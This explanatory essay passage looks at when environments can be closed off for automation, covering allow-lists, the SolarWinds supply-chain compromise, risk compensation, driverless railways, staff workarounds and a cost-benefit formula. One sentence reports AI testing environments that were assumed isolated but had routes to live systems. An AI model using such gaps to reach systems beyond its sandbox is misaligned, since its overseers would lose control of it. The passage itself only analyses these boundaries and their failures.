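An *allow-list* is the equivalent of a fence in a computer network. It names the programs, addresses or devices that a system may accept, and the system refuses everything else. To check a program, the computer calculates a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and runs the program only if the hash is on the list. Changing one character in the file changes the hash, so an intruder gains nothing by trying 5,000 variations on a known attack.

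An allow-list blocks any program that isn't on it, so unlike an anomaly detector, it doesn't have to distinguish attacks from harmless unfamiliar programs. But it also hinders people who have a good reason to do something new.

For some devices, keeping the list up to date takes little work. A pump that delivers drugs into a patient's vein may need to exchange data with only one server, so its list has one entry that hardly ever changes. But if each of 2,000 employees needs one new website or program a week on their work computer, the hospital gets 400 requests every working day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 33 hours a day, which is more than four people can do full-time. Reviewers under that pressure may start to approve everything, and the list then excludes very little.

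### How closure fails

Things can still cross the boundary of a closed environment. In January 2025, a private drone flew into closed airspace near Los Angeles and made a hole in the wing of a plane fighting the Palisades fire. In 2020, it emerged that intruders had hidden malicious code in a genuine update to SolarWinds' Orion, a network-management program, and that about 18,000 customers had installed it. An allow-list that trusts the maker's signature would accept such an update. In 2026, several AI testing environments that their operators had assumed were isolated turned out to have routes to live systems.

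Checking that a boundary is sound means listing every route across it, and that list can be incomplete, just as a robot's list of obstacles can. A leak may also do more harm because the boundary exists. Suppose a fence reduces the number of people who walk in front of warehouse robots by 99 per cent, and the operator responds by letting the robots go three times as fast. Each collision then has nine times the energy. If the harm rises in proportion, the fence and the extra speed together still reduce the expected harm by 91 per cent, but anyone who does get in is in much more danger than before.

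Conditions inside the boundary can also change, even if the boundary stays where it is. The Docklands Light Railway in east London has run trains without drivers since the 1980s, with an attendant on board and no platform doors at some stations. Hawkins explains that it began as a small system and kept operating under its original permissions as demand grew. Crowding made the original arrangement less safe, so at peak times and on the busier stretches the attendant now works from the control panel at the front.

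The equipment used to close an environment can make it vulnerable in new ways. RATP Dev warns that metros' digital components become obsolete faster than the rest of the railway, and that greater connectivity exposes the lines to cyber threats. Platform doors, which keep passengers off the track, do not protect the control system from these threats.

People also work around boundaries that get in their way. If a warehouse gate takes 30 seconds to unlock and a worker passes through it 60 times a shift, the worker spends half an hour a day waiting, and someone will eventually prop the gate open. A doctor who can't send a scan to a specialist through the hospital's network may photograph the screen with a phone. In both cases the official system can appear closed while people work outside its rules.

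### Can any environment be closed at a price?

One could object that an environment is open only because nobody has yet paid to close it. Railways have fences and motorways exclude pedestrians, and most people accept both. With enough money, a city could give robotaxis their own roads.

This is partly right, and one can write down when closing is worthwhile. Let *N* be the number of exceptions a year that the machine would otherwise mishandle, *L* the average loss from each, and *r* the share that the boundary prevents. Let *W* be the yearly saving from automation, such as wages, *K* the yearly cost of building and maintaining the boundary, and *V* the value of the service lost. Closing the environment is worthwhile if

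*W* + *r*·*N*·*L* > *K* + *V*.

In a warehouse, the owner gets most of the benefits and most of the drawbacks of changing the environment, so the owner has good reason to weigh them correctly. On a public street, the benefits and drawbacks fall on different people. Suppose a city fences off a road for robotaxis, and 5,000 people a day have to walk two minutes further to cross it. Together they lose about 167 hours a day, but the robotaxi company's accounts don't include that time. If taxpayers also pay for the fence, the company could want the project even if it would leave the city as a whole worse off.

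Exclusion can also defeat a place's purpose. A street exists so that anyone can use it, including children, market traders and ambulances, and a street that admits only approved vehicles is more like a railway. Not every boundary is unfair. The level platforms that driverless trains need, for example, would help wheelchair users in London. But the people a boundary would shut out need a say in whether to build it, and they don't get one if the decision rests on the company's calculation.

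Even unlimited money may not make full automation work against an opponent. Platform doors keep *r* high once installed because metro passengers mostly don't try to defeat them. An intruder looks for whatever route is left, so *r* falls over time unless the defender keeps spending. The defender also has to leave some routes open. A hospital can restrict its pumps to one server, but it can't refuse all email from strangers, because some may come from new patients.
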